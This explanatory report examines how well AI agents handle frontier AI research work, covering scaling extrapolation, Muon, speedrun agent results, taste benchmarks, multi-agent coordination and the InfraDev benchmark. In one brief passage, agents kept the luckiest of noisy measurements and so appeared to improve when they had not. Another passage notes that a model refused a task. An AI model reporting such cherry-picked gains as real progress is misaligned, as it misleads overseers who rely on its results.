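The curves cross where *C*^0.02 = 1.2, at about 9,000 times the compute of the smallest run. At a million times, B's reducible loss is about 9% lower than A's, and A would need roughly six and a half times as much compute to match it.

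A team that dropped the loser at each rung would drop B at the first. Even a trial with 1% of the large run's compute would show only a tie. The evidence for B is in the trend, and the trend is easy to misjudge. Suppose the team gets A right but makes a small error in B's exponent:

| B's fitted exponent | Compute at which the curves cross | B compared with A at a million times | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
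| 0.06 | 83 million | 5% higher | A |
| 0.07 (true value) | 9,100 | 9% lower | B |
| 0.08 | 440 | 21% lower | B |

If the team has run B only at 1 and 100 times the smallest compute and measures the second loss 5% too high, it will estimate a scaling exponent of 0.06. A longer ladder is safer because, with runs at 1 and 10,000 times the smallest compute, the measured loss would have to be about 10% too high to produce the same estimate. But a ladder that goes up to 10,000 times in tenfold steps uses 1.1% of the large run's compute for each idea, or 22% for 20 ideas. The team therefore has to abandon most ideas on less evidence than it would like.

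The calculation also assumes that each rung compares the methods fairly. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a variant of the Muon optimiser that changes the strength of weight decay (a small pull of every parameter towards zero) during training. The variant had looked clearly better than ordinary Muon when both used the same settings, but those settings happened to suit the variant. After careful tuning of both methods, about 90% of its advantage disappeared. The rest was real, and the share that survived tuning rose from 10% to 13% and then 21% across three model sizes. A team that skipped the tuning would have overrated the idea, and one that tuned only the smallest model might have dismissed it too soon. The comparison took 81 runs, and the largest model had only 15 million active parameters.

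Some of the most valuable ideas seem to improve with scale. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* describes experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023, in which the savings from new methods grew with compute. This is a reason to compare how methods improve with scale, as well as which one is currently ahead. The finding is less useful for judging a new idea, because the algorithms in such a study are mostly ones already known to be important.

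### Muon, from a small contest to Kimi K2

Muon is an optimiser, the algorithm that updates a model's parameters at each training step. It is now one of the main alternatives to the standard AdamW, and it began in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The starting model was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records, the third of them using Muon, and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

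AdamW scales the update to each parameter separately, while Muon computes the update for each hidden-layer weight matrix as a whole. Muon keeps a running average of the matrix's recent gradients, which is usually large in a few directions and small in the others. It then orthogonalises this average so that the update is about equally large in every direction.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, made two changes to use Muon in its Moonlight model, which had 16 billion parameters. *MeqMuon* (2026) gives the modified rule, which in slightly simplified form is

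new *W* = *W* − *η* × (*ρ* × √max(*m*, *n*) × *O* + *λ* × *W*)

where *W* is a weight matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, *O* is the orthogonalised update, *η* is the learning rate (the overall step size), *ρ* sets the typical size of a change and *λ* is the strength of weight decay.

Without the square root, parameters in larger matrices would change less per step, because an orthogonalised matrix has entries of typical size 1/√max(*m*, *n*). The change would be about 1/32 of the learning rate in a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and 1/128 in a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix. With the square root, the typical change is *ρ* times the learning rate, whatever the matrix's shape. Moonlight used a *ρ* of 0.2 to match the typical size of AdamW's updates.

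The other change was weight decay, which stops parameters from growing steadily during a long run. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) calls it essential for stable training of large models. A contest run lasts only minutes, so parameters have little time to grow.

Moonshot had another problem while preparing Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. Attention layers give every pair of tokens a score that determines how much one token affects the other. In larger trials with Muon, some of these scores grew explosively, which can make training unstable. Moonshot added a step called QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights that produce a score whenever that score exceeds a set limit. The company reported that the full run then processed 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in loss.

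DeepSeek later also used Muon in its V4 model, with a *ρ* of 0.18. An idea from a one-node contest thus carried over to models thousands of times larger, which supports using small tasks as a source of ideas. But nothing in the contest indicated that Muon would need QK-Clip, and Moonshot learned this only through runs that few outsiders could afford.

The contest is also a poor guide to which of its ideas matter most. In a note from April 2026, METR classified the 77 records by how inventive they were. Shallow and moderate changes, such as moving to a newer software library or adjusting the batch size, accounted for a factor of about 21 in the total 31-fold speed-up. All the deeper ideas together contributed a factor of only about 1.5. They include Muon, the one contribution that the note names as having reached frontier-scale models. Someone who ranked the records by seconds saved could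 easily have put a software upgrade ahead of Muon.

### Agents in the speed contest

Four of the 77 records, set between late 2025 and early 2026, credit an AI agent alongside a human. METR rated the ideas behind all four as shallow to moderate. One record fused several operations into a single kernel, and another changed the learning rate and began training on shorter texts. In the second case, the agent also noticed a bug that people had missed for months, in which compiled code ignored one of the settings. Recent human records were often of the same kind, and four cases are too few for a comparison, so METR did not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than humans. It is also unknown how much the human partners guided the agents, or how many attempts failed.

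METR then ran agents on the contest itself. Its July note measured each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value than people only below that budget. Interviews with two leading contestants suggested that each further 1% of speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. METR started its agents from a record set in March 2026, gave them four nodes of GPUs and spent more than $10,000. It estimated horizons of between $0 and $3,000, so the best agents matched little more than a 1% speed improvement by humans.

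GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were at the bottom of that range. Both seemed to make steady progress, but when METR retested them, their final programs were no faster than the starting point. The agents had been keeping the luckiest of many noisy measurements. The same thing can happen whenever a developer picks the best of many small experiments. If 100 changes have no effect, the best of them will on average look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the baseline. A developer that chose changes this way could fill a large run with ones that don't help.

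GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* compares their horizons with the human effort put into the contest, which METR estimates at roughly $250,000, and notes that several stronger models had already appeared by then.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs, including some by those models, on a version of the contest devoted to optimisers such as Muon. Lower scores are better, and the starting method scores 3,290 while the human record is 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the two. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% in about three days, and GPT-5.5 closed 8% in one. Long runs made a large difference, since Fable 5 had closed only 41% after the first day.

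The setup differs from METR's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but agents have evidently become much better at this kind of search since the spring. People still held the record in these results. None of the agents had to predict which of its improvements would still help in a model a thousand times larger, and nobody has reported testing them at that scale.

### Choosing experiments with feedback

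Winning a contest takes programming skill and a sense of what to try, which researchers call research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn measure some of this taste separately in TasteVal, where the model only designs the experiments and a fixed coding agent runs them. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU.

In a published example that is not among the eight real tasks, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a model with 33.5 million parameters. Each language counts equally in the score, but there are 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. Giving Zulu an equal share would mean repeating its text more than four times. The researcher has to find out by experiment whether that is better than giving Zulu a smaller share, and how much effort to spend on removing spam.

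Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks, at least two on each, with the same coding agent and computing budget. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, and had 4 to 16 hours beforehand to study the field. The benchmark compares models with the best human attempt on each task, so the standard is higher than a typical expert's performance.

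Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This is like reaching the expert's final score after about 17 of the 40 hours. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but excluding that task for everyone barely changes the result. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The result is strong evidence that a model can direct small experiments well, but weaker evidence of how fast this ability is growing. Efficiency has recently doubled every three months, but the quality of the final result, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of recent acceleration. For a large run, finding a better method may be worth much more than finding the same method sooner.

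The experiment records also show weaknesses that would matter when choosing what to scale. The strongest human participants first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so its apparent improvements could have been due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in 540 final submissions from 18 models. The human submissions contained none either, so the tasks and the short time may explain this as much as the models' limitations do.

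In a separate test, models had to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. The naive guess is that the next score will equal the last. The best models have closed about half the gap between that guess and the limit set by random variation, and on the current trend they would not close 90% of it until October 2030. A developer that cannot try everything before a large run needs something closer to prediction than to efficiency, and progress on prediction looks much slower.

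### Judging proposals without feedback

Models do much worse when they have to judge research without running it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

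The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Nearly all the models were statistically close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best models on general tests of agents. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and the results can't show which models judge proposals better than others.

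Part of the failure may be specific to the test. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models' judgments depend too much on how closely each one answers it. A better prompt might correct this.

Models showed weak judgement of this kind on two other benchmarks. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asks models to choose between two options at decision points in research and engineering projects. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 59.7%. A model gets credit only if it chooses correctly with the options in either order, so random guessing would score 25% and the result is not comparable with the 60% on TASTE. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-generated research proposals with work that human researchers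 later published. The models often took up the same topics but seldom the same concrete approaches, and their proposals matched human ideas only 18% as well as other people's work did. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to human papers in presentation and furthest behind in chance of success.

### Why the two results can both be right

TasteVal and TASTE reward different things. In TasteVal, a model can try a bad idea, see the score fall an hour later and try something else, whereas in TASTE it chooses once and never sees a result. Experiments in TasteVal are judged by whether they improve the score. In TASTE, a model that disagrees with the experts is marked wrong even if the proposal it prefers would have worked better. In a LessWrong discussion of TASTE, one of its creators distinguishes taste in research that is easy to verify from taste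 in research that is hard to verify, and doubts that training on one hard-to-verify benchmark would carry over easily to others.

Running many experiments can make up for poor judgement about which ideas to try. Suppose one idea in ten works, and a quick test reliably shows which. A researcher who can test 20 ideas has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. A researcher with better judgement, whose ideas work one time in five, has a 99% chance. If each can run only two tests, the chances are 19% and 36%, so better judgement nearly doubles the chance of success. A benchmark that allows many quick experiments will therefore tend to understate the value of choosing ideas well beforehand.

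Choosing what to put into a large run falls between these two situations. The developer has plenty of feedback from small runs, as in TasteVal, but little or none at the scale of the large run. It has to decide whether a trend will continue, whether a fair comparison would change the ranking, and whether a method might fail in a way that no small run has shown, as happened with Muon's attention scores.

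Neither benchmark tests this. TasteVal gives the model its research problem and scores the result at the same small scale, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they do not measure one part of taste, the choice of problems. When they put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated probability that better taste alone could make AI research keep speeding up rose from 51% to 88%. That calculation assumes that the unmeasured parts of taste improve as fast as the measured ones, and that the trend on one GPU also holds at frontier scale.

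There is no good human standard for these choices either. Each researcher sees only a few large runs in a career, and each run changes many things at once. DeepSeek put many components into V4 without working out which were essential, so the model's success is weak evidence that any one of them was the right choice.

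## Coordination and knowledge held inside an organisation

One person rarely decides alone what goes into a large training run. Anyone who wanted to add a component to DeepSeek's V4 model had to fit it in with the work of about 270 colleagues. An agent on a small-scale research task has no colleagues, so its score doesn't measure how well it can coordinate with others.

Suppose an engineer wants to change how the training software loads data. They first have to find out why it works as it does. An odd-looking limit may be a mistake, or it may be there because an earlier run crashed without it, and perhaps only the person who added it knows which. To get GPUs for a trial, the engineer has to persuade someone that it deserves them more than another team's trial does. They also have to agree on a data format with the team whose code saves and restores runs. While the trial runs, someone else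 may merge a change that shifts the results. Unless the engineer knows what the other teams are working on, they may spend days looking for a fault in their own code before suspecting this. If the engineer's change fails, they should tell people, or a colleague may waste the same GPU time on it next month.

Benchmark designers settle nearly all of this in advance. The instructions explain what matters, and the agent has its GPUs to itself.

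### Newcomers and insiders

Much of this knowledge comes only with time on a project. METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take people, mostly contractors who are new to the code. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, but METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project.

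In a small test, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from METR's code, split one in two, and had both a maintainer and a contractor attempt four of the resulting six. Maintainers graded the results as they would a pull request, where 1 means ready to merge and 0.25 means the code needs changes first.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's grade |
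|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that fails because a folder is missing | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 76 min | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Half of the divided issue (the contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 64 min | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

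The contractors took about 12 times as long as insiders on average. If that ratio held for long tasks, a job that takes a newcomer 40 hours, roughly the limit of today's best agents, would take an insider a little over three hours. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, agents would need about 13 more months to progress from tasks that take a newcomer a given time to tasks that take an insider the same time.

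Four small issues can't support that extrapolation, and the table also fits a different explanation. The extra time varies much less than the ratio, ranging from 64 to 93 minutes, as it would if a newcomer spent a fixed time learning the codebase and then worked at normal speed. If that learning took 80 minutes, a newcomer would take 17 times as long on a five-minute fix but only 3% longer on a 40-hour task. The slowdown on long tasks is probably somewhere between these two predictions, because larger jobs need more background. Kwa and colleagues note that new junior engineers often take weeks to become useful to a company.

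METR designed its benchmark tasks to need little background, which is fair to agents and contractors but leaves out the work on which insiders have the biggest advantage. In 50 recordings that METR's staff watched, contractors still spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. METR's David Rein told AXRP that much of the challenge in real work is figuring out what to do. Skill also matters, and METR wrote in a note that top engineers, such as those at leading AI laboratories, would be faster than its contractors.

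Agents also lacked different knowledge from human newcomers. Contractors often didn't know the tools, and one had to ask what DVC was (a program for tracking versions of data). The agents, which used models from 2024, knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. None of them completed the comment-writing issue in about 30 attempts, although a maintainer needed only five minutes. These models are long out of date, but the insider's advantage also appeared in the trial by Becker and colleagues. Developers in that trial had made an average of 1,500 commits to their projects, and AI slowed them down most on the issues they knew best.

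### One agent, several experiments

An agent that runs several experiments at once has to coordinate them, even without colleagues. It must remember what each experiment is for, notice when one has stalled and divide up the remaining time. Agents had many opportunities to fail at this in ResearchGym, the benchmark built from published papers.

Garikaparthi and colleagues published their results in February 2026. Their main agent used GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. Across five tasks with three runs each, the agent beat the strongest existing method in 1 of 15 runs and produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks. The winning run, on explaining predictions from time series, also beat the original paper's method on average, with a result 27% better on one measure and 13% worse on the other.

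Progress usually stopped after about nine hours, and giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not help. Telling the agent the paper's central idea raised its average score but did not get it past the existing methods, so a shortage of ideas was not the main problem.

When the agent received a tool for running experiments in parallel in the background, its average score fell from 0.39 to 0.13, on a scale where 1 matches the published result. On one task it started three training jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. An agent that used Claude Opus 4.5 made the opposite mistake and kept waiting for a training job that had crashed just before 1 p.m. It checked the log at least six times that evening and noticed that nothing had changed since lunchtime, but assumed that the software was delaying its output.

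With twice the time and money, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.24 and GPT-5.2-Codex 0.62. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones are probably better at monitoring experiments. According to figures OpenAI released in November, its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Agents' ability to plan over several days may be improving more slowly. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 still gave up on its approaches far too early.

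### Teams of agents

When several agents share a codebase, each knows only part of what the others are doing. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the smallest case, in which two agents receive separate requests for the same code, as engineers on different teams might. Some pairs of requests depend on a shared interface, so one agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. Other pairs conflict because both agents have to change the same code. A solution that satisfies both requests always exists, but in the conflicting pairs, merging two solutions that are each correct on their own does not produce it.

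With Claude Opus 4.8, the agents satisfied both requests this often:

| Arrangement | Conflicting requests | Shared interface | Token cost on conflicting requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Both at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Both at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
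| Both at once, with messages and agreed checkpoints | 32% | 77% | 2.23 |
| Both at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

Individually, the agents were mostly competent. When two agents worked in parallel on conflicting requests, in 58% of the failures each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two passed both sets of tests. When the agents needed a shared interface, in 53% of the failures the code merged without warning and then broke because a name or data format didn't match. A colleague's change can break an experiment in the same way.

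Exchanging messages helped the agents much less than knowing each other's tasks. They usually discussed the right subjects, but they read messages too late or agreed on a design and then wrote code that did not fit together. The last row of the table comes close to the single-agent case because Mediratta and colleagues told both agents to solve both problems.

Every pair in the test was chosen to interact, so these rates do not show how often agents would collide inside a company. A manager who foresaw a collision could give both requests to one agent, which is also the cheapest arrangement in the table. That gets harder when thousands of requests arrive from people who don't know about each other. The difficulty is not specific to one model. *CooperBench* (January 2026) found that pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent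 given the same work.

Larger teams have done better when all the agents share one goal. The coding company Cursor put hundreds of agents on a single codebase. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how the first version failed. Agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file that only one could edit at a time. They held the file for too long, so 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three, and they avoided the hard tasks. Cursor then divided them into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which only carry them out. This team wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week.

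In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) coordinated a team of AI agents without planners. Each agent claims a piece of work, merges its own results and posts what it learns to a shared log, including failed approaches so that other agents don't repeat them. The agents had six hours to rebuild each of five large programs. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 19.3% of the tests on average, and 128 agents passed 28.8%. On pandoc, a document converter, increasing the number of agents from 128 to 1,024 raised the pass rate from 50.9% to 55.1%.

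Zhan and colleagues fixed the time but not the total computing power, so the larger teams could use far more of it. Using more computing power to meet a deadline may make sense for a company, but it is a poor choice for a developer whose agents and experiments compete for the same chips. The agents also had an existing program to imitate, so they avoided most of the arguments a research team has about what to build.

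### Where staff time goes

Agents inside an AI developer also have to coordinate with people. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges, according to Fortune (2026). In October, Anthropic's economics team published a study of how the company's staff now work, based on agent logs, surveys, calendars and hiring records.

*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports that by August, the agents that employees started were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for someone to reply. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need over half their working hours to read all the text their agents produce. Employees responded by building tools to manage their agents, and this "meta-work" has grown.

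If people answered instantly, the sessions could finish up to five times as fast, but projects would not necessarily speed up as much. A waiting agent costs little, and someone who supervises six of them may be using their own time well. Still, the figures suggest that people's attention now limits how much agent work the company can use.

Coordination among people has not decreased so far. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta* (2026) reports that some staff at these companies find that AI makes their jobs harder, and that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic can work more than 90 hours a week during major development pushes. The TechSpot accounts are individual complaints, and competition between the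 companies could explain the long hours just as well.

Agents also add to the competition for computing power. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. Someone has to decide whether that money would be better spent on experiments. None of the team tests above required agents to argue for a share of a limited budget.

### Whether agents need the same coordination

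A team of agents may not need to work like a team of people. An agent can read a company's documents, messages and old code reviews far faster than a new hire can. Albanie, writing on LessWrong, uses the term "context overhang" for the information that agents could use but do not yet receive. In response to METR's original paper, Albanie predicted that time horizons would rise sharply, partly because agents would receive more of this information. METR's next results were above the trend, but they only weakly support this explanation because METR's tasks need little context and come with no company records.

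According to Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic says its staff already use Claude to gather context for work that once meant searching several systems and coordinating across teams, and that this work now begins with a single prompt. This is a company's description of its own product. Measuring how much access to the company's records helps would require comparing the same agents on the same tasks with and without them.

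Mediratta and colleagues measured the effect of one kind of record, the history of an agent's edits, and found it harmful. A second agent that could see this history overwrote the first agent's edits in 30% of hand-offs, compared with 15% when it saw only the current code. Agents with the history often compared the earlier edits with their own instructions and replaced them as mistakes. Agents without it sometimes assumed the same code was existing behaviour and built on it. The history showed what had changed but not which request the change was for. Giving agents a company's messages might fix this, if those messages explain the reasons for the changes.

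Copies of a model can also share what they learn with almost no effort, as with the log in *Agensh*. But copies tend to have the same ideas. In more than 20 ResearchGym runs on one task, every agent arrived at a variation of the same method. A thousand such agents would understand each other easily, but they might explore much less than a thousand researchers would. Agents can still take on different roles. Zhan and colleagues saw agents with identical instructions begin to specialise once there were 128 of them.

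Needing fewer people would reduce coordination the most. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who might have to coordinate. The 270 people behind *DeepSeek-V4* form 36,315 such pairs. If agents allowed 27 people to do the same work, there would be only 351 pairs, although each person would have many more agents to supervise. Anthropic's extra meetings are weak evidence against this idea, because the company has been hiring while the number of agents it used grew. A fair test would need a developer that kept its research team small.

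## Building tests from real engineering and research work

Evaluators can get closer to frontier development by testing agents on problems that engineers or researchers had to solve in their jobs. Such a problem comes with its real codebase and at its real size, so evaluators don't have to guess which difficulties to include. But they still have to turn it into a task that an agent can attempt alone and a grader can score, and at each step they can accidentally make the problem easier, harder or unfair.

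*InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark built from large changes to the software that trains and runs AI models. Its 36 tasks come from three open-source projects: Megatron-LM, which trains models across many GPUs; vLLM, which runs finished models; and verl, which is used for reinforcement learning. In each task, an agent has two and a half hours to reimplement a pull request that the project has already merged.

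### From a merged change to a task

The three projects merged 21,389 pull requests between January 2025 and September 2026. Deng and colleagues kept those that changed at least 1,000 lines, added new tests and were not later reverted, then picked by hand the ones that concerned each project's core functions. This left 36 tasks, about one for every 600 pull requests. The average task changes 17.4 files and 1,818 lines, roughly a hundred times as many lines as the issues in METR's maintainer study. Twenty of the tasks need several GPUs.

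These rules favour new features and optimisations over bug fixes. Nineteen of the tasks add a feature, 15 make something faster or cheaper, and only one fixes a bug. The rules would exclude a one-line fix even if the bug took a week to find.

The agent starts from the code as it stood just before the merge. The merged change is the reference solution, which the agent doesn't see. Restoring old code also means restoring the software it depended on. The 19 Megatron-LM tasks come from a five-month period but need six different versions of one library.

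The evaluators then have to check whether the reference solution passes on their own machines. Some of the projects' tests fail or don't run on the hardware that Deng and colleagues used, even with the reference solution in place. They count a task as resolved if the agent's code passes at least as many test cases as the reference does, so that agents don't lose credit because of the evaluators' hardware.

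### Deciding what counts as success

The tests that came with the original pull requests turned out to be weak for grading an agent's code. In 24 of the 36 tasks, none of these tests checks a numerical result. Of the 15 changes meant to save time, memory or communication, 13 have no test that measures the saving, so an agent could leave out the optimisation and still pass. The original engineers probably measured the saving themselves and saw no need for a permanent test.

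Deng and colleagues had an AI agent write additional hidden tests. It lists what the pull request promises, then writes deliberately wrong solutions that pass the official tests but break one of the promises. Finally, it writes tests to catch them. A hidden test has to give the right result on four kinds of code:

| Code | Required result |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | Passes three times in a row |
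| Code from before the change | Fails |
| Hollow version, in which every new function only raises an error | Fails |
| Each deliberately wrong solution | Fails, despite doing as well as the reference on the official tests |

One of the verl changes illustrates the problem. In reinforcement learning, a trainer updates the model while a separate program, the rollout engine, uses a copy of it to generate answers. After every update, the trainer sends new parameters to the engine. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, a full copy is two terabytes. The pull request reduces this traffic by sending only the parameters that changed since the last step.

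A selective update has to include the position of each entry as well as its value, so

bytes sent = changed entries × (bytes per value + bytes per position)

In the hidden test, 655 entries have changed, but the deliberately wrong solution sends all 65,536. If each value takes two bytes and each position takes four, the correct solution sends 3,930 bytes. Sending all 65,536 values without positions takes 131,072 bytes, about 33 times as many. With these sizes, sending only the changed entries saves traffic as long as fewer than a third of all entries have changed.

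The wrong solution still leaves the engine with exactly the right parameters, because overwriting an unchanged entry with the same value has no effect. Comparing the two copies would therefore miss the error, but the hidden test catches it by counting the entries sent.

A selective update also depends on what happened at earlier steps. If the trainer's record of what it last sent is wrong, the first update may work but the second may leave old values in place. Deng and colleagues found errors of this general kind, in data that persist between calls, in 35 of the submissions they analysed. In 15 of those submissions, only the hidden tests caught the errors.

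Hidden tests can also be too strict. The acceptance check includes many wrong solutions but only one that is correct. An engineer might reasonably send changed entries in small blocks, sending a few unchanged entries as well but storing far fewer positions. A test that required exactly 655 entries would reject this solution. Checking the tests against several independently written correct solutions would reduce the risk.

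### How the agents did

Six models each made one attempt at every task. The results by project were:

| Project | Submissions | Passed all official tests | Also passed the hidden tests | Rejected by the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 114 | 58 | 45 | 22% |
| verl | 42 | 35 | 18 | 49% |
| vLLM | 60 | 9 | 6 | 33% |
| All | 216 | 102 | 69 | 32% |

On verl, GPT-6 Sol passed the official tests on all seven tasks but resolved only three, so relying on those tests alone would have been very misleading.

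GPT-6 Sol resolved the most tasks, 14 of 36 (38.9%). Tencent's HY4 preview resolved 13, and the weakest model resolved nine. Tencent staff helped build the benchmark. These differences mean little with so few tasks, since the best score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 55%. The six models tested did not include GPT-6 Astra or any version of Claude, so the best agents can probably do better.

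Most failures were near misses, since every model passed between 74% and 83% of the test cases on average. The most common fault, found in 48% of the submissions analysed, was code that did not fit the surrounding program, for example because it broke an interface used by other modules. Agents also made 24 submissions with wrong numerical results, all of which used a wrong formula. One computed a loss of 19.95 when the correct answer was zero. Deng and colleagues, who build such systems themselves, had expected rounding to be the main difficulty.

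Other errors appeared only under special conditions. A CUDA graph records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it without rerunning the surrounding Python code. This saves time, but it silently skips any Python step that should run on every call. On the four tasks built around CUDA graphs, 60% of submissions had an error that appeared only under special conditions, compared with 15% on the other tasks.

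Agents rarely looked for such problems themselves. They wrote their own tests in 94 of the 103 runs that Deng and colleagues traced, but fewer than 2% of the checks in those tests concerned memory, time or traffic. Written advice may be an easy way to improve this. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved ten of the Megatron-LM tasks instead of eight when it received general advice to measure resources, check every caller of a changed function and compare results with a simple reference, though two extra tasks could be luck.

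### What the prompt supplies

Deng and colleagues also tried the original pull-request descriptions as prompts, testing two models on the 19 Megatron-LM tasks. The number of tasks resolved fell from ten to none for GPT-6 Sol and from eight to none for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This collapse is weak evidence about the models' ability. The tests call functions by name, and the original descriptions often leave the names out. An agent that writes a correct function under a different name fails when the test tries to import it, and so would an expert engineer. If a task's tests use ten new names and an agent guesses each correctly 70% of the time, it would get all ten right in only about 3% of tasks. On the job, engineers choose the names themselves or agree on them with colleagues, so they don't need to guess them.

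The prompts in the main benchmark avoid this problem. Each one lists every name, parameter and data format that the tests rely on, along with the behaviour they check, but leaves out the algorithms and numerical values. An automatic check rejects prompts that omit a necessary name, and an AI reviewer rejects prompts that give away part of the solution.

However, the prompts also list which files should change and what each new module is for. Deciding this is a large part of the work in a change that spans 17 files, so the prompts give the agent much of the design. They do not give it the implementation, as Deng and colleagues rightly argue from the fact that no model resolved more than 52.6% of the Megatron-LM tasks. The 38.9% therefore measures how often an agent can carry out somebody else's plan, which is an easier job than the original engineers had.

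A third kind of prompt, which adds only the necessary names to the original description, could separate the two effects. If agents did almost as well as with the full prompt, they could apparently work out the other requirements from the code. If they did much worse, the difference would measure how much they depend on people to spell out those requirements. Cognition's harder version of FrontierCode suggests that the drop would vary a lot between models.

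The zero scores are some evidence that the models had not memorised the pull requests in detail. The pull requests are public, and a model that remembered one in detail could have supplied the missing names, but neither model did so often enough to resolve a single task. A model might still remember the general approach, which would help it once the prompt provided the names.

### OpenAI's own problems

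OpenAI has built tests from its private work, including one in which models try to reproduce pull requests by the company's engineers. This test is closer to frontier development than one built from any public library, and models are much less likely to have seen the answers on the web. OpenAI's own models could still see them in training if the company trains on its internal code. To prevent this, it would have to keep the code changes used in the test, and any later code that includes them, out of the training data.

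OpenAI chose the problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A by how much delay they had caused rather than by the size of the fix. This brings in the work that InfraDev's filter excludes, because a subtle fault in a training run may hold up a team for days even if the fix is trivial.

Problems of this kind are harder to turn into fair tests than pull requests are. The agent should receive the code and logs as they were before anyone knew the cause, without the engineers' later messages about it. The evaluators also have to decide how much material to include. If they supply only the log that contains the clue, they have already done most of the search, but if they supply everything from a large cluster, the agent may have far more text than it can read, which was also true for the engineers.

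A model could score low on such a test and still be useful for everyday work, because the test includes only problems that OpenAI's staff could not solve quickly. A high score would be more informative, because the problems were difficult and important enough to delay real projects. But outsiders can't inspect the problems or check the grading.

### Epoch AI's work, graded by hand

Much research has no tests to pass, so the alternative is to judge an agent's output as an employer would. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues for this approach. It cites GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from many occupations on which models matched human experts soon after its release, while the economic effects of AI remained small. It recommends giving up some rigour and trying AI on tasks that people at an organisation regularly do.

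Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, built tests from three of his own tasks in February 2026. In one, Claude Code had to rebuild the web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The result worked as a website, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original. Ho counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result. That standard can catch faults that nobody thought to put on a checklist, but it depends on one person's preferences.

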